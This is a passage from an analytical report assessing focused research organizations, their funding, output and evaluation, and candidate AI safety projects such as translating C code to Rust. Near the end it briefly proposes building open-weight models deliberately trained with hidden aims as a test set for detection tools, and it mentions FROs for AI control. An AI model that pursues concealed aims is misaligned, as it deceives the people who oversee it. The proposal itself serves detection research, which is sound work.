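The ARPA programme, named after DARPA and the agencies modelled on it, is the model most similar to an FRO. Both have a defined goal and a deadline, but an ARPA manager coordinates teams that belong to other institutions. Gamick told the National Academies that an FRO works best when the parts of a project depend on each other so closely that a single core team has to do most of the work. The 2020 memo suggested that an ARPA programme could also lead to an FRO as its second stage.

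Start-ups have the right kind of team but a different incentive. Rodriques expected that a company founded to map a mouse brain would get distracted by selling its microscopes or maps of small pieces of tissue, and never finish the map. He considered OpenAI as a possible model because it had just begun taking investors' money while capping their returns at 100 times their investment. He thought most FROs could not copy it because they had no clear way to earn money.

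Wagen thinks people are too quick to rule out companies. In his essay, he jokingly proposes a small, for-profit FRO with a budget of around $10 million, then admits that this is just a start-up. His serious point is that a lot of applied research now done in universities could pay for itself. Convergent would agree that a project should be a company if it can become one without giving up its purpose, so they mostly disagree about how many such projects there are.

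Watney's X02 is also bigger than Convergent's FROs. He proposed 25 laboratories across all three kinds, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, with at most 70% of them renewed for a second term. The smallest award would total $70 million, compared with $50 million at the top of Convergent's range. He also proposed planning grants of $1 million to $3 million, called X04s, for teams that are not ready for a full award. The US National Science Foundation has since announced its own X-Labs programme.

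### Work without a known goal

The most common objection to FROs is that they suit only engineering problems whose solutions people can already describe. Gamick more or less accepts this. She told the National Academies that FROs tend to take on problems with a roadmap and fallback plans, and to avoid "totally unpredictable discovery".

Henry Lee, who has built an FRO, argues in *Building Science Under Real Constraints* that scaling up a field before it has the right concepts can lock in the wrong ones. A large team that sets out to measure everything will organize its data around whatever categories exist at the time, and other scientists will then build on those categories. He would use small exploratory groups until someone understands the problem well enough to scale up.

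In the FAS interview, Rodriques answers the complaint that FROs are too rigid by saying that an organization's form should follow from its mission. He says the original advice to fund an FRO for five years and then close it was a guideline, and that founders who need three years, seven years, or three separate projects should have them. This flexibility does not make FROs suitable for open-ended discovery, and Rodriques does not claim that it does. Some missions need a different kind of institution. He describes FutureHouse, a laboratory he co-founded, as "a bit different from a canonical FRO".

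Convergent's partial solution is to start smaller. Gamick wants to fund more "seedling" projects, in which a few people test the riskiest assumption before anyone pays for a full team.

Lee's warning applies to AI safety, where researchers still disagree about basic concepts. An FRO could build a secure facility for testing models, because engineers can specify what the facility must do. Building a large dataset of deceptive behaviour by AI models would be riskier. If the team chose a poor definition of deception, the mistake would affect every detector trained or tested on the data.

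### How much money FROs could absorb

An FRO in the middle of Convergent's range would have 20 people and $35 million to spend over five years. That is $7 million a year, or $350,000 per person-year, including equipment and premises. The $35 million is realistic. Convergent has raised almost $400 million since 2021 and launched about ten FROs, which is just under $40 million for each, though some of that money pays for Convergent's own work.

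Spending $1 billion a year on FROs would take about 143 of them running at once, with nearly 2,900 staff. Since each lasts five years, someone would have to launch about 29 a year, while Convergent has launched two or three a year. If each FRO spent $50 million over three years instead, only 60 would need to run at once, but if each spent $20 million over seven years, it would take 350.

FROs may run short of good problems before they run short of money. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that there are perhaps 100 to 200 suitable problems in all of science. An FRO for each, at $35 million apiece, would cost between $3.5 billion and $7 billion. At Ransohoff's lower estimate of $37 billion a year, the new giving would cover even the larger sum in about ten weeks. Rodriques hoped in his thesis that the US government would eventually start 100 FROs a year, which would use up the problems within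 two years.

The estimate comes from Convergent's early surveys, and solving some problems will surely expose others. But even if the true number were 600, the total would be only $21 billion.

AI safety can have only a small part of this. If the field has ten suitable problems (a guess to show the scale), ten average FROs would cost $70 million a year and employ 200 people. That is about a sixth of the $440 million a year that AI safety would receive if donors paid out 1.2%, the sceptics' figure, and gave a tenth of that money to the field. At Ransohoff's 10% payout, the ten FROs would take less than 2% of the field's share.

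## What the first focused research organizations have produced

Convergent's FROs have released datasets, software and laboratory methods in fields from pharmacology to oceanography. Only the proof software Lean clearly has many users outside the organization that works on it. It is too early to know how much scientists will use most of the others.

The almost $400 million behind the FROs came from more than 30 donors, according to Convergent Research's *About us*. They include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund AI safety. Few figures for the budgets and staff of individual FROs are public. Donors committed $50 million in March 2023 to launch two new FROs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. Another FRO, Imprint, had raised $15 million, according to a May 2025 report on the jobs site Simplify.

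The table covers the nine FROs that Marblestone and Gamick described in 2025. Convergent Research now lists a tenth, CHI-FRO, which plans to build standard computer models of the human mind.

| FRO | Goal | Main product | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO | Better software for proofs that computers can check | Work on the Lean language | Wide outside use |
| EvE Bio | A map of the human proteins that approved drugs act on | Dataset of drug-protein interactions | Public release |
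| [C]Worthy | Reliable measurement of carbon removal in the ocean | Atlas and modelling software | Public release |
| Cultivarium | A way to grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth conditions | Public release |
| E11 Bio | Brain-wiring maps at a hundredth of the cost | A labelling and tracing method, PRISM | Pilot in mouse tissue, tools public |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) | Protein analysis of single cells, 100 times cheaper | A method for running many samples together | Method described |
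| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound that can image and alter brain activity | An imaging device | Human tests and a spin-out |
| Imprint | Tracing chronic disease through immune memory | A model of how immune cells develop | Early research |
| Dragonfly | A telescope that maps very faint matter | A prototype | First images |

### Lean

Marblestone and Gamick credit Lean with helping Google DeepMind's AI systems reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They say it also helped Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reach gold-medal standard a year later. Lean suits AI because a model can try thousands of proofs, and Lean will reject the faulty ones without a mathematician reading them. Several winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, also use Lean.

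This is good evidence that Lean is useful, since the users are independent and some have spent heavily on building around it. How much the FRO added is less clear. MIT credits the FRO with releasing the language, but Lean already worked and had people who wanted it when Convergent chose to back it. Nobody has published an estimate of how Lean today differs from what its existing developers and volunteers would have made by now without the FRO.

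Lean's adoption may have gone so well because people already used it when its FRO began improving it. This let the team avoid the risk of building something nobody wants, which most of the other FROs still face.

### Datasets and software without known users

Drugs often act on proteins other than their intended target, which can cause side effects or suggest new uses. EvE Bio tests approved drugs against human receptor proteins and publishes the results. Marblestone and Gamick call its dataset the largest of its kind available to the public. The dataset's size shows that the team can run a big testing programme, but its value depends on how other scientists use it. A good sign would be a laboratory using the data to predict an unknown side effect and then confirming it by experiment.

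[C]Worthy works on methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air by changing the ocean's chemistry. One method adds alkaline material to seawater so that the water absorbs more of the gas. The team's atlas estimates how efficient this would be in different parts of the world. CarbonPlan, an established climate-data non-profit, helped package and distribute the team's models. The atlas could help a company choose a site or a regulator check a claim, but its estimates come from models and still need to be tested at sea.

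Cultivarium, one of the first two FROs, tries to make unfamiliar microbes usable in the laboratory. It has released software that uses a microbe's genome to predict how to grow it, and a tool for recording the small details of laboratory technique. Marblestone also told FAS about an automated laboratory for getting DNA into new organisms. These steps are useful but still fall well short of making any microbe usable. The obvious measure of progress is how many previously ungrowable species other laboratories now grow with Cultivarium's help.

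### E11 Bio's brain-mapping method

E11 Bio has published the most detail about its work. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* dates the FRO to 2021, while E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization* dates it to 2022. E11 Bio's chief executive, Andrew Payne, was a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory alongside Rodriques.

Most of the cost of a connectome comes from correcting mistakes. Software traces each neuron through a stack of images, but it often splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together. In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) cite a recent project in which people made over a million corrections to trace about 1,500 mouse neurons, which they say implies a cost of tens of billions of dollars for a whole mouse brain.

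PRISM reduces these mistakes by giving neurons different labels. The team injected a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins. Every neuron picked up a random selection. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible combinations, excluding neurons with no marker. The team then swelled slices of the brain to five times their size in a gel to make fine detail visible under an ordinary light microscope. Seven rounds of staining and imaging showed which proteins each neuron contained.

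In the pilot, 80% of cells had a unique combination of labels. With the labels, software could trace a neuron about eight times as far before making a mistake. Finding the edges of neurons more accurately accounted for a factor of four, and rejoining pieces with matching labels accounted for the rest.

The eightfold gain is over single-colour images and applies only to neurons that took up the labels. A full connectome must include every neuron, which Payne and colleagues say would require combining PRISM with other staining methods. The sample measured a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, about 1/50,000 of a mouse brain.

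The hundredfold cost cut is still a forecast. E11 Bio (2024) anticipated a reduction of at least that size, and a year later the team saw "a clear path" to it. Even if E11 succeeds, a map that would have cost tens of billions of dollars would still cost hundreds of millions.

One outside reader of the team's preprint, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, called the automatic correction fantastic but could not find data to support the claim that it reconnects neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. The reader also noticed that accuracy rose steeply between three and six marker proteins and levelled off at around 12 to 18. This could matter because E11 suggests doubling the number of proteins to label a whole brain.

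Other laboratories can order the DNA through Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection* and download the code and images. E11 was still looking for early users when it announced the release, so PRISM's availability doesn't show that other laboratories have adopted it. E11 Bio's *Careers* page advertises for someone to manage petabytes of imaging data, which suggests that the team is scaling up.

The project also departed from Rodriques's original plan to put everyone under one employer. E11 developed the methods and analysed the images, but Rodriques and a colleague, Sung Yun Park, led the imaging with three outside laboratories. This collaboration may have worked because it had a core team with its own staff. If so, FROs may do well by organizing academic partners, without employing everyone themselves.

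### The 27-fold figure in proteomics

PTI works on proteomics, the measurement of the proteins in a sample. To measure several samples at once, scientists attach chemical tags of slightly different mass to the protein fragments from each. They can then run the samples through a mass spectrometer together and use the tags to tell them apart.

Sources describe PTI's main result differently. Marblestone and Gamick report a more than 27-fold increase in how many samples PTI can analyse in parallel. In the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) interview, Marblestone described the same figure as an improvement in "cost-performance". FAS's later *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, which argues for federal funding of independent laboratories, describes it as a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics.

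A gain in throughput can cut costs by a much smaller factor. Suppose one sample needs $10 of machine time and $5 of preparation. Running 27 samples together reduces the machine time to 37 cents each, but preparation still costs $5, so the total per sample falls from $15 to $5.37, a little under threefold. The real saving depends on how much of a laboratory's bill is for machine time, and on whether the measurements stay as accurate. Marblestone and Gamick say that quality improved.

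In October 2025, PTI posted a preprint on how to design tags for 1,000 samples at once, and Convergent Research (2025) shared a post about 100- to 1,000-fold gains in measurement speed. The design is still far from a kit that other laboratories can buy. PTI works with academics and contract research companies, whose prices would be a good test of whether costs have fallen.

### Spin-outs, transitions and closures

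Forest Neurotech shows how an FRO's work can pass to a company. It saved months by using ultrasound chips from an existing manufacturer, Butterfly Network. Marblestone and Gamick say it was the first to image human brain activity with such a chip. One of Forest's internal projects then became Merge Labs, a company trying to connect brains to computers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it had joined Merge's first funding round.

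A company can raise the large sums needed to turn a research device into a medical one. But Forest's donors paid for a public good, and whether they got one depends on what other researchers can still use and at what price. This problem could be worse for an AI safety FRO, because outsiders might trust its tests of AI models less if the team moved a donor-funded testing tool into a company part-owned by an AI developer.

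Marblestone told FAS that a small number of FROs had also become new non-profits, but he did not name them. All nine FROs in the table are still on Convergent's list, so none appears to have closed. A list of names would not show whether a project had lost staff or lowered its aims. Marblestone and Gamick mention replacing executives and changing strategy, but do not say at which FROs.

If these projects are as risky as their supporters say, a few should fail. Convergent may have chosen unusually well, or it may be too early to see failures, since most FROs have not reached the end of their funding. A more worrying possibility is that projects that should have stopped are still running. Future donors would learn more from an account of one FRO that missed a go/no-go milestone, and what its board did next, than from another list of successes.

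### The British launches

Britain now has at least three FROs. One of them, Bind Research, started outside Convergent with support from a government programme. It studies "disordered" proteins, which have no fixed shape, so chemists find it hard to design drugs that attach to them.

Convergent and ARIA launched two more focused research organizations in April 2026. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) reports awards of £14 million to Meridial and £7 million to Echo Labs. Meridial is building a microscope system to follow the connections between neurons in living animals over time, which a map of dead tissue cannot show. Echo Labs wants to measure ecosystems well enough to forecast how they will change. Both teams are still hiring, so it is too early to judge their work.

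The Echo Labs award is about half the low end of Convergent's usual range, but Convergent Research (2026) describes both awards as initial. Starting small would also fit Gamick's interest in seedling projects.

Of the nearly 100 applicants and five residency teams, only two had become FROs by April. Neither works on AI, although the call invited proposals on mathematics for safe AI and one residency team was working on AI hardware. The other teams may still find funding. So far, the process has attracted ideas related to AI safety but has not turned any of them into a working institution.

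### Who has assessed the model

Nearly all the favourable evidence comes from Convergent and others with a stake in FROs. FAS, where Marblestone and Rodriques were once fellows, cites the drug dataset, the ocean atlas and the proteomics figure in its case for more federal money. The claims may still be true, and anyone can inspect some of the products. But these sources keep citing the same few successes without new evidence that people use them.

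Marblestone and Gamick's table of FROs has a column headed "contribution/proof of use", but only Lean's entry names outside users. The other entries describe something the FRO built, released or measured. Convergent counts an unused tool as a failure, so most of the portfolio is unproven by Convergent's standard.

Marblestone told MIT that the early tools were concrete evidence that FROs work, "because no other entity could have released these tools". That is hard to know, and brain mapping gives some reason to doubt it. Payne and colleagues cite a separate team, Tavakoli and colleagues, who in 2025 published their own light-microscope method for reconstructing mammalian brain tissue. Existing institutions have also coordinated large mapping projects without an FRO. A group including the Janelia research campus, Google and British laboratories has mapped all 166,700 neurons in a male fruit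 fly's central nervous system, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. Mapping a mouse brain is much harder, though, so E11's cheaper methods may still be necessary for that.

Convergent has better evidence on recruitment. Its founders worried that scientists would not join an organization that offered neither tenure nor shares. They have since hired senior people from universities, companies and government, including former heads of academic departments. This shows that FROs can assemble teams, though they still struggle to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid posts. An AI safety FRO would need many of the people those companies want.

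Running the teams has been harder. Some founders were slow to make big decisions or reluctant to release work before it felt perfect. Convergent now advises FROs to get executive coaches and, early on, to hire operational and technical leads with industry experience.

Gemma Milne is leading a study of FROs at the University of Glasgow. Her team will use interviews and documents to follow the British residency and launches, according to the university's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025). The study should reveal a good deal about how FROs start and which British funding rules hinder them. It will not show whether FROs produce more than other institutions, and Convergent's British arm is a partner in the research.

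### The forecasting pilot

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the forecasting site Metaculus ran another exercise in autumn 2023, described in FAS's *Predicting Progress*. They set two milestones for each of five short FRO proposals in the life sciences. They then recruited 20 experts to review one proposal each, and received 19 complete reviews. Reviewers estimated the chance of reaching each milestone by 2031, and how much reaching it would matter to science and to society.

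Metaculus advertised the project as a way to inform the allocation of $50 million. FAS later said it could not offer the authors funding, so the forecasts cannot show how well real FROs perform. The exercise had no control group, and FAS called it a test of a review method rather than an experiment.

For three proposals, reviewers thought the second, more ambitious milestone was about half as likely as the first. Some reviewers also found that a team could technically meet a milestone while missing its point. One milestone was to screen tens of thousands of genes and "publish promising new interactions". A reviewer wanted separate steps, including proof that the genes were active and a plan to share the collection with other scientists. FAS concluded that authors should not write their milestones alone, which is a useful warning because Convergent's teams often revise theirs.

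FAS's scoring system also implies that a $50 million project needs a very high score to match a typical research grant per dollar. Reviewers scored impact from 1 to 10, and each extra point meant twice the impact. A separate group of academics gave the average R01, a standard American health research grant of $1 million to $2 million, a score of 5.2 for scientific impact. A $50 million FRO costs 25 to 50 times as much, so to match the R01 per dollar it would need to score log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 to log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 points higher, or between 9.8 and 10.8. That is near or above the top of the scale, even if the project were certain to succeed.

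The reviewers' scores centred somewhere above 5. This is only weak evidence against FROs, because the reviewers were not comparing value per dollar, and probably few people can judge a fiftyfold difference in impact on a scale from 1 to 10. Still, a donor should ask why one FRO would do more good than 25 ordinary grants, and it is not enough to answer that the FRO would be important.

### What a fair evaluation would measure

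An evaluator would first need each FRO's original proposal, including its budget and the date by which it expected results. Donors could easily require new FROs to publish theirs. Teams could still change course, but outsiders would see what they had changed.

Someone with no tie to the FRO should test its product. For PRISM, an independent laboratory could label its own tissue and count the hours of human correction still needed. For PTI, the laboratory could calculate the full cost of each sample, including preparation and failed runs. Downloads are a poor measure of use because people download many things they don't keep using. It would be better to know how many laboratories still use a product a year later, and what they would have used without it.

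The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group. Evaluators could follow good proposals that did not become FROs, starting with the three other teams from the British residency. They could also compare FROs with similar projects elsewhere. For example, the University of Vermont is starting a five-year, $19 million brain-imaging facility with the University of California San Diego, as NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) reports. Its budget and term are close to an FRO's, but professors will run it within universities. Evaluators could compare how many outside scientists use the facility with how many use E11's tools.

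A handful of cases cannot settle the matter because the teams and problems differ too much. The US National Science Foundation could get better evidence from its X-Labs, which FAS says have a budget of up to $1.5 billion. If reviewers found more good proposals than they could fund, they could choose among the nearly equal ones by lottery and track both those funded and those not. The sample would still be small, but the most persuasive founders would not automatically end up in the funded group.

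The evaluator should also add up the value of the whole portfolio instead of counting successes. If the FRO's work on Lean turns out to be worth more than $400 million to mathematics and computing, Convergent's donors will have done well even if every other FRO fails. But nine modest successes might not justify the money.

By Marblestone's ten-year standard, nobody should judge E11 or Cultivarium until about 2031. Donors deciding whether to fund AI safety FROs in 2027 cannot wait that long, but they could pay someone to ask the laboratories that have downloaded EvE's data or ordered E11's DNA what they did with it.

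## Safety projects that could be run as focused research organizations

Convergent is considering FROs to help control AI systems and improve cybersecurity, according to Marblestone and Gamick, but it has not yet launched one for either purpose. Other groups have proposed many possible safety FROs, but few of the proposals include both a budget and a defined endpoint. The most complete plan is *The Great Refactor*, by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, which the think tank IFP published in August 2025. They propose spending about $100 million over five years to translate 100 million lines of old, widely used open-source code with AI into Rust, a programming language that prevents a common kind of security flaw.

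This would make computers harder for anyone, including AI systems, to break into. It would not make an AI model itself more trustworthy, so it counts as AI safety only in a broad sense.

### The flaw that Rust removes

Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, languages that leave the programmer to make sure a program uses memory correctly. A memory mistake caused Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. To check that a server was still connected, a computer could send it a short message and state the message's length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the letters followed by whatever was next to them in memory, sometimes including secret keys.

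The clean-up cost at least $500 million, by the estimate that Bradley and Sastry cite. OpenSSL had five core developers at the time.

A Rust program would have stopped with an error instead of sending the extra data. The Rust compiler also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, another common mistake. Bradley and Sastry attribute around 70% of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory errors. Programmers can bypass some of Rust's checks by marking a block of code "unsafe", so a translation brings the full benefit only if it contains little unsafe code.

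### Translating and checking

The FRO would first rank libraries by how widely used they are, how much they matter for security, how well maintained they are and how hard they are to translate. AI models would then write the Rust versions. To check each translation, the team would run the library's existing tests, feed the same random inputs to the old and new versions and compare their behavior, and have experts review the new code. The FRO would also have to persuade maintainers and Linux distributors to adopt the new versions.

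A tool from Intel, built for a DARPA programme on turning C into Rust, shows how this can work (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*). The tool divides a program into small pieces, such as single functions, and translates each one after the pieces it depends on. The compiler rejects any draft that contains unsafe code. The tool then puts the new piece into the old C program, behind a small wrapper, and runs the tests on the combined program. If a test fails, the model tries again.

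The tests are essential. When Arvinte and Cornelius translated 112,000 lines of a version-control program without them, the result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but several commands crashed. In one place, the program compared the memory addresses of two objects instead of their contents. In others, the model had left empty placeholders where functions should have been, which the compiler accepts. After a developer spent eight hours and $6.50 of model time on repairs, the official benchmark script ran without crashing and one important command gave exactly the right output. The repairs were cheap, but these checks do not show that the whole program is correct.

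They also translated 80 small C projects that had expert-written tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations passed 99.4% of the tests, but only 75 of the 80 projects passed all of theirs, and a library that fails one test in a hundred may be unusable.

Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, thinks the checking problem is hard enough to fund a three-year doctoral project on it. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) points out that C programs sometimes rely on behaviour the language leaves undefined. In such cases it isn't clear what a faithful translation should do. Intel's tests avoid the problem by covering only defined behaviour.

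### What 2026 models do to the cost

Bradley and Sastry's detailed budget comes to $98.15 million, or about $1 per line of code. Almost $70 million would pay for 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check translations, and $10 million would fund grants to maintainers. AI models would cost $5 million, or 5 cents per line.

Several projects in 2026 provide figures to compare with those 5 cents. The lowest is from *I Spent $174 Transpiling 12 Open-Source C Projects (28K Lines) to Rust* (Momeu, 2026). The highest is from the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner did this in 11 days with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

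| Project | Lines translated | Model cost | Cost per line | Cost of 100 million lines at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momeu | 28,000 (C) | $174 | 0.6 cents | $0.6 million |
| Arvinte and Cornelius | 112,000 (C) | About $2,500 | 2.3 cents | $2.3 million |
| Bradley and Sastry's budget | 100 million (C and C++) | $5 million | 5 cents | $5 million |
| Sumner | 535,496 (Zig) | About $165,000 | 31 cents | $31 million |

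Sumner's rate is the best guide to the cost of finished code because it includes repeated reviews by other copies of Claude and fixes until Bun passed its entire test suite. Intel's 2.3 cents paid for a first draft that crashed. At Sumner's rate, the Great Refactor would cost about $124 million, which is more than Bradley and Sastry planned but not enough to make it unviable.

The saving in labour is larger. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year to do the work by hand. At that speed, 100 million lines would take 560 person-years, compared with under ten at the speed of the AI port. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes Galen Hunt of Microsoft, who similarly wants one engineer to convert a million lines a month.

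Bradley and Sastry expected that human review would take longer than translation, and this now looks right. Each of their 15 Rust engineers would have to approve about 5,800 lines per working day for five years. Nobody can read code carefully at that pace, so nearly all the checking would have to be automatic.

Even excellent automated tests miss bugs. Bun's tests include more than a million individual checks, and its port from Zig to Rust still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from an instruction inside a debugging check. Zig always runs such instructions, but Rust removes the whole check from the version that users receive, so a feature that still worked for the developers stopped working for users.

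The port also kept a lot of unsafe code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated in May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and judged that about 9,300 could be removed. Some of the rest exist because Bun calls C and C++ libraries. Intel's ban on unsafe code is stricter, but existing C programs can't use the resulting code without wrappers, which usually need unsafe code themselves. Prisma, an outside company that runs the new Bun for its customers, found the port helpful but said people still needed to audit the unsafe parts.

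### The claimed savings

Bradley and Sastry estimate that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. They assume that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of them, and that an exploited one costs $4.8 million on average. The expected cost of a vulnerability is therefore

$3,000 + 0.005 × $4,800,000 = $27,000.

To save $2 billion, the translation would have to remove about 74,000 memory vulnerabilities. If these are 70% of the total, the code must contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds, or roughly one per thousand lines. The proposal includes neither this number nor a justification for it, although the savings estimate depends on it.

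The 0.5% may also be too high. IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) cites figures showing that 5,803 Linux kernel vulnerabilities were published in 2025 and that attackers were known to have exploited one of them. At that rate the expected cost falls to about $3,800 and the total saving to about $280 million. Most of that saving would be repair costs, which the project saves only if someone would otherwise have found and fixed the bugs. The kernel may be unusual, and some attacks go undetected. The project could plausibly do little better than break even, or it could save several billion dollars if it prevented a few disasters like Heartbleed.

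Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that there will be none of these savings unless people install the new code, and that attackers will move to other methods, such as tricking employees.

### Maintainers and Rust experts

The maintainers of these libraries may not want the translations. A volunteer who has spent years on a C library would receive a large amount of unfamiliar code in a language they may not know. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, told IT Brew that the 500 most used open-source projects usually have between one and five developers each. If the FRO translated 500 libraries, they would average 200,000 lines each. The $10 million for maintainers would give each project $20,000 over five years, and each of the five staff working on adoption would handle 100 projects.

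Bun avoided this problem because its own creator wanted the change. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists what such a project needs: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. The Great Refactor would look for libraries that are widely used, short of maintainers and well tested, but libraries short of maintainers will seldom be well tested.

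AI can help with the tests too. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests for a library exercised 88% of the branches in its code and cost $13. The libraries had at most 3,500 lines each, and Arvinte and Cornelius do not claim the method would work on code with millions of lines.

The shortage of Rust experts matters less for the FRO than for everyone else, because the FRO needs only 15 Rust engineers to check translations, and $200,000 a year should attract some good ones. But hundreds of libraries would need people who can maintain Rust for decades after the FRO closes. If the original maintainers refuse, the FRO will have created a second, unmaintained version of each library. A better goal than total lines translated would therefore be the number of translated lines that major Linux distributions install by default and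 that a named maintainer has agreed to support.

### Funding and the alternatives

The Great Refactor has some funding, but far less than $100 million. According to IFP, Bradley has received grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to "explore founding a nonprofit". The full plan would cost about twice the top of Convergent's usual budget range.

Existing organizations already fund or do parts of this work. DARPA funds research on translation methods. Prossimo, a project of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), replaces important components one at a time. ISRG's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) reports that its memory-safe version of sudo, which controls administrator access, became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others for open-source security, partly to help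 maintainers cope with a flood of bug reports from AI tools.

Under Convergent's test, a project should not be an FRO if an existing body could do it with more money, and Prossimo looks like such a body. Bradley and Sastry say they considered another DARPA project, a government team and a federally funded research centre, but they don't list expanding Prossimo. The best argument for a new organization is that one checking system could serve hundreds of libraries, and that this approach needs a larger engineering team than replacing components individually. The riskiest assumption is that maintainers will accept the results. A donor could test this first by paying for work on ten neglected libraries and seeing how many maintainers accept it within a year. At $1 a line, two million lines would cost $2 million.

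### Four smaller candidates

The ideas in the table are less developed. The finish lines are examples of what a board might accept, since nobody has published agreed ones.

| Project | Product | Users | Possible finish line | Why existing bodies don't do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Proofs that important programs meet their specifications | Operators of critical systems, including AI data centres | Proofs for 20 named programs, all in use | Lean's developers work on the language, and volunteers can't afford the proofs |
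| Hardware for AI governance | An open design for a device that checks what AI chips are running | Governments and AI developers | Paid attackers fail to defeat a prototype within six months | Chipmakers have little demand for it, and rivals may not trust one company's design |
| Shared model experiments | Remote access to the inner workings of large models | Academics and small non-profits | None for a permanent service | One already does |
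| Open safety data | AI models with known, planted aims | People who build detection tools | 100 models whose planted aims outsiders have confirmed | Academics get little credit for upkeep, and companies keep their best data private |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. AI models can now write many of the proofs for Lean to check, so the difficulty shifts to writing a correct specification. If someone specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

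A team could write specifications like this for encryption software or the controls on an AI data centre, but not for an honest AI model, because nobody knows how to define honesty mathematically. IFP has asked for proposals to build benchmarks and training environments that would make AI better at verifying complex systems, work that would also suit an FRO. The Great Refactor would help, because Rust code is easier to verify than C. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a DARPA-backed project to translate C into Rust in a way that allows formal verification.

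Hardware governance came closest to becoming an FRO, as one of the five concepts in the British founder residency. IFP describes the kind of device proposed, which would let a company prove that its computing cluster runs only models that have passed a given safety test, without revealing the models or their data. Governments could use such proofs to check compliance with a law or treaty.

The residency team working on it was not one of the two that became FROs, and it is unclear whether the team has found funding elsewhere. Not being chosen is little evidence against the idea, since Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) set a goal of launching at least one FRO from the five teams. Building and attacking a prototype is a well-defined engineering job that an FRO could do. But the device would be useful only if companies or governments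 agreed to install it, which the team could not control.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, already provides a shared service for experiments on large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A researcher sends a short program stating which of a model's internal values to read or change, and the service returns the results. Sharing makes sense because a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Storing it would fill the memory of ten 80-gigabyte chips, and running it would take more.

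Since the service already exists, a safety donor who likes it should give it a larger, longer grant. Researchers will need it for as long as they study large models, so an FRO's five-year limit would be a drawback. An FRO might still make sense for a defined addition, such as a secure way for outsiders to study the internals of a company's private models.

A dataset project has a clearer end. One useful dataset would be a collection of open-weight models deliberately trained to pursue hidden aims, with full records of the training. IFP wants AI investigators that can uncover a model's aims, and their developers could use the collection to measure how often the investigators succeed. The main risk is that the collection would go out of date. EvE Bio's drug data should stay useful because human proteins change very slowly, but tests on the models of 2027 may reveal little about those of 2032.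 The team should probably spend as much effort on a method for making new test models cheaply as on making the first hundred.

### Solving alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Many researchers consider it the most important problem in AI safety, but an FRO could not sensibly take it on directly because its board would have no agreed way to decide whether it had succeeded. One researcher might call a model aligned if it follows instructions, another only if it also refuses harmful ones, and a third only if its internal workings show no hidden aim. A model could meet one of these standards and fail another.

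A stronger version of the objection would rule out FROs for most alignment research. Henry Lee's argument about scaling up too early implies that a fixed goal may commit 20 people to the wrong question for five years. The technology also changes quickly. A team that set out in 2021 to study programs that complete text would have finished in 2026, when many of the urgent questions are about agents that work alone for hours.

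Convergent's flexible milestones only partly address this, since each team's final aim stays fixed. A fixed aim works for E11 Bio because people agree on what a cheaper brain map would be, but in alignment people disagree about the final aim itself.

A better reply is that researchers who disagree about theory can still use the same tool. Marblestone and Gamick give the example of DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a cent. Doctors used sequencing to choose treatments, ecologists used it to identify species from water samples, and many of the uses surprised its developers. None of this required people to agree first about the causes of disease. Similarly, a researcher who expects AI models to hide their aims and one who thinks this unlikely could use the same facility to look inside them.

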